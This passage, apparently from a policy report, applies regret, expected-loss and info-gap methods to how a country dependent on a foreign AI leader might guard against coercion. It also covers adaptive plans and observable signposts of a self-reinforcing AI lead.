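A policy's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best policy for the future that occurs. If the leader turns to coercion, the best policy is the country's own programme, with a loss of 40. Buying access then has a regret of 60, and joint limits have a regret of 6. The limits have a regret of 5 if the lead fades and 6 if the leader shows restraint, so their worst regret is 6. A government that wants to minimise its worst regret would choose the limits, and it doesn't need probabilities to make that choice.

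The two rules disagree because they treat the 5 per cent chance of coercion differently. To see how much the probability matters, let c be the chance of coercion and keep the other two futures in the same proportion to each other. The expected losses are:

buying access: 1.47(1 − c) + 100c

joint limits: 6.95(1 − c) + 46c

Buying access and the limits have equal expected losses when c, the chance of coercion, is about 9 per cent. Above that, the limits have the lower expected loss, and above 40 per cent the country's own programme has the lowest. Two ministers who put c at 1 and 5 per cent should both buy access, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. If they put it at 5 and 15 per cent, the disagreement affects the choice, and they know to investigate c. The 9 per cent threshold is awkward because the probabilities that experts give for AI catastrophes of various kinds fall on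 both sides of it.

The losses are just as uncertain as the probabilities. This table shows which policy has the lowest expected loss if coercion is less or more harmful than the analysts assumed, by the same factor under every policy:

| Harm from coercion | 0.5% chance of coercion | 5% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the first estimate | Buy access | Buy access | Buy access |
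| As first estimated | Buy access | Buy access | Joint limits |
| 10 times | Buy access | Joint limits | Own programme |
| 100 times | Joint limits | Own programme | Own programme |

The harm in the table varies by a factor of 1,000, but only three policies come out best across that range. The government therefore needs to know only roughly how bad coercion would be, enough to tell which part of the table applies. But if it considers all of these cases plausible, it still has no clear best choice, because each policy is best in at least one of them.

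Choosing by regret also depends on the estimated size of the harms. If coercion were ten times as harmful, the worst regret would rise from 6 to 60 for the limits but stay at 10 for the country's own programme, so a government using this rule would choose the programme instead.

The next step is to improve a policy where it does badly, which for the programme is when the leader never turns to coercion. Suppose the country can share chips and staff with its neighbours, and this cuts the programme's losses in that case from 10 and 12 to 5 and 6 without weakening its protection against coercion. Its worst regret falls to 4, which is now lower than that of the limits. It also has a smaller loss than the limits in every future, so the government can drop the limits without settling any dispute about probabilities. Buying access still has a lower expected loss than the programme at a 5 per cent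 chance of coercion, 6.4 against 7.2, but the chance at which another policy becomes better falls from 9 to about 6 per cent.

The example has so far treated the leader's behaviour as fixed, but that behaviour may depend on the policy. A country that relies completely on the leader's models is easier to threaten. With the original losses, the limits would have the lower expected loss if they left the chance of coercion at 5 per cent and buying access raised it to more than about 7.5 per cent. An analyst who gave each future the same probability under every policy could easily miss this.

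### Info-gap theory

The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* presents robust decision-making and four other approaches, including info-gap theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. An analyst using info-gap theory starts with a best estimate and a maximum acceptable loss, then calculates how wrong the estimate can be before a policy's loss could exceed that maximum. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust.

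Suppose the third country's best estimate for the chance of coercion is 5 per cent and it can accept an expected loss of up to 15 points. With the original losses, buying access stays acceptable until the chance reaches about 14 per cent, and the limits until about 21 per cent. The true chance can therefore be 9 percentage points above the estimate under the first policy and 16 under the second, so the limits are more robust. If the country can accept an expected loss of no more than 8 points, only buying access meets that target at the best estimate.

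The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the theory, objects that it only tests a policy near the best estimate. If the estimate is 5 per cent and the truth is 50, a policy that tolerates an error of 16 points is no protection. He also argues that the theory is a version of maximin, a much older rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. Supporters reply that every decision must start from the available information, and that officials can compare the results for several levels of acceptable loss. The objection is serious for AI gaps because the estimates differ so much that the best one may be little better than a guess. Analysts who use robust decision-making can avoid this problem by covering the whole range from the start, if they know how wide it should be.

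### Who chooses the futures?

Whoever writes the list of futures can decide the result before anyone runs a model. The third country's list omits a future in which the leader signs the agreement, cheats on it and then coerces everyone who trusted it. Suppose that future is added, with losses of 100 for buying access, 40 for the original frontier programme and 90 for the limits. The worst regret for the limits then rises from 6 to 50, and the programme has the lowest worst regret, at 10. This future is plausible, because in games about an AI race, somebody usually cheated on the agreements players reached.

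The list of policies matters too, at least for a government that chooses by regret. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, cutting the country off from foreign AI altogether, with losses of 60 if the lead fades, 60 with restraint and 10 with coercion. Nobody wants this policy, and its worst regret is 59. But it lowers the smallest possible loss from coercion from 40 to 10, which changes every other policy's regret:

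| Policy | Worst regret with three options | Worst regret with four |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access | 60 | 90 |
| Own frontier programme | 10 | 30 |
| Joint monitored limits | 6 | 36 |
| Isolation | – | 59 |

Adding an option that the government will reject switches the recommendation from the limits to the programme. An official who wanted the programme could add such an option on purpose. Expected loss does not have this flaw, because adding an option does not change the expected losses of the others.

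Analysts can also reintroduce probabilities without saying so. An analyst might report that a policy fails in 30 per cent of the simulated futures, but that figure depends on how the analyst chose those futures, as do the shares in Sytsma's simulations.

The most practical objection is that caution costs money. In the original example, the limits cost 5 points more than buying access if the lead fades and 6 points more if the leader shows restraint, and the government thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that one or the other will happen. On average the limits cost 2.5 points more. A government that paid this much to guard against each of ten dangers would give up 25 points, which it could have spent on hospitals or schools. Limits on AI might also delay useful medicines, and a table that scores only the harm from an AI gap would omit that delay.

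Defenders of robust methods have good answers to some of these objections. Calculating expected loss also requires a list of futures and losses, as well as probabilities, so it is open to much of the same manipulation. With robust decision-making, critics can add a future they think is missing and rerun the models, or apply their own probabilities to the same runs and see whether the recommendation changes. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants experts, officials and the public to work out solutions together, which would make it harder for one adviser to control the list.

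Defenders can point out that the method shows what a government gives up by being cautious. The limits raise the average loss by 2.5 points and reduce the worst loss from 100 to 46. Whether to accept that trade-off is a political question, and a rich country might reasonably answer it differently from a poor one. Analysts also don't have to base the choice on worst regret alone, and many use it as only one of several comparisons.

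The defence is weakest for futures that nobody imagines. Adding more simulations does not help if, for example, they all assume that the leader is a state and the real threat comes from a company. A rival government also will not take part honestly in another country's planning, and unlike the rain that California's water planners prepare for, it may change its behaviour once it learns the plan.

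### Plans that change with the evidence

A country can often make caution less burdensome by waiting to see how events unfold. In an adaptive plan, it starts with a policy that works for now and lists what would make that policy fail. It then picks observable signs of trouble, called signposts, sets the level at which it will act, called a trigger, and prepares its response in advance. London's flood planners, for example, monitor the sea level in the Thames estuary and use its rise to decide when to improve or replace the city's defences.

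The third country could buy access now and keep enough staff, chips and contracts ready to start its own programme quickly. Suppose the preparation costs 2 points, so the losses are 3 if the lead fades and 4 with restraint. If a warning comes in time, coercion costs 45 points, and if it does not, coercion costs 100. With an 80 per cent chance of a timely warning, the average loss from coercion is 56, and the plan's expected loss is:

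0.50 × 3 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.05 × 56 = 6.1

This is slightly better than the 6.4 for simply buying access, but the advantage depends on good signposts. It disappears if the chance of a timely warning falls below about 69 per cent or if false alarms are common. Suppose a false alarm leads to a loss of 8 points, because the country starts a programme it doesn't need. The plan is then worse than simply buying access if false alarms occur in more than about 4 per cent of the futures without coercion. A government that looked only at the worst regret would see no benefit, because a missed warning still leads to a loss of 100.

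The warning also has to come early enough for the response to work. If a national programme takes three years to build, a sign that appears one year before coercion begins is almost useless. Sytsma warns that waiting for certainty about a growing lead is itself a choice, and that the harm from it grows faster the longer the follower waits. His simulations support early action most clearly when the lead comes from self-improving AI. He recommends separate plans for a lead that grows through self-improving AI and one that grows through investment, since they respond to different policies, and he wants governments to prepare their options and decision procedures in advance.

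### Which signposts can anyone observe now?

Sytsma advises governments to look for signs that a lead has begun to reinforce itself, instead of only tracking which country has the best model. He proposes three indicators: how fast countries deploy AI, how heavily they reinvest in hardware, and how much developers learn from deployment. Other researchers have suggested measures that could serve the same purpose. Outsiders can observe some of these much better than others:

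| Signpost | Suggested by | What outsiders can observe | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in deployment | Sytsma | Surveys and company data on how many people use AI | How much work AI does |
| Reinvestment in hardware | Sytsma | Capital spending by large companies | How much of it comes from income that AI produced |
| Learning from deployment | Sytsma | Almost nothing | Developers' internal data |
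| Time others need to replicate a capability | Sullivan and Feldman | The lag between released models | Unreleased models and an agreed trigger |
| National capacity to run AI | Pruet and colleagues | Rough estimates of computing power | Routine measurement |

Spending on hardware is the easiest of Sytsma's indicators to follow, because listed companies publish their accounts. He cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of $102.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That figure measures how much companies spend, but his model depends on how much more hardware a country buys when its income rises. To estimate this, analysts would need several years of data and would have to separate spending funded by AI profits from spending funded by investors who expect profits later.

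Learning from deployment is the hardest to track, and nobody has measured how strong its effect is. A developer could compare how much its models improve with and without user data, but it has little reason to publish the result.

His three indicators also don't directly measure self-improving AI, which produced nearly all of the largest income gaps in his simulations. The closest evidence is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, but it covers only one company and includes a guess about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

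Watching the income gap would not give enough warning. If a leader starts out 28 per cent richer than the follower and the logarithmic gap grows at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, the leader would be 6 times as rich after 20 years. At 15 per cent a year, it would be about 150 times as rich. Yet after two years, it would be 36 per cent richer at the lower rate and 40 per cent richer at the higher one. Economists could easily attribute a difference that small to exchange rates or a recession.

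A third country that depends on foreign models can use a simpler trigger, such as the leader restricting access, which government orders and company announcements usually make public within days. A plan with this trigger would have reacted in June 2026, when foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models. But a leader can restrict access without using its lead to coerce, so the trigger could produce a false alarm. A government could respond in stages, for example by moving essential services to an open-weight model within weeks of a cut-off and starting a much more expensive national programme only if the restrictions continued or came with political demands.
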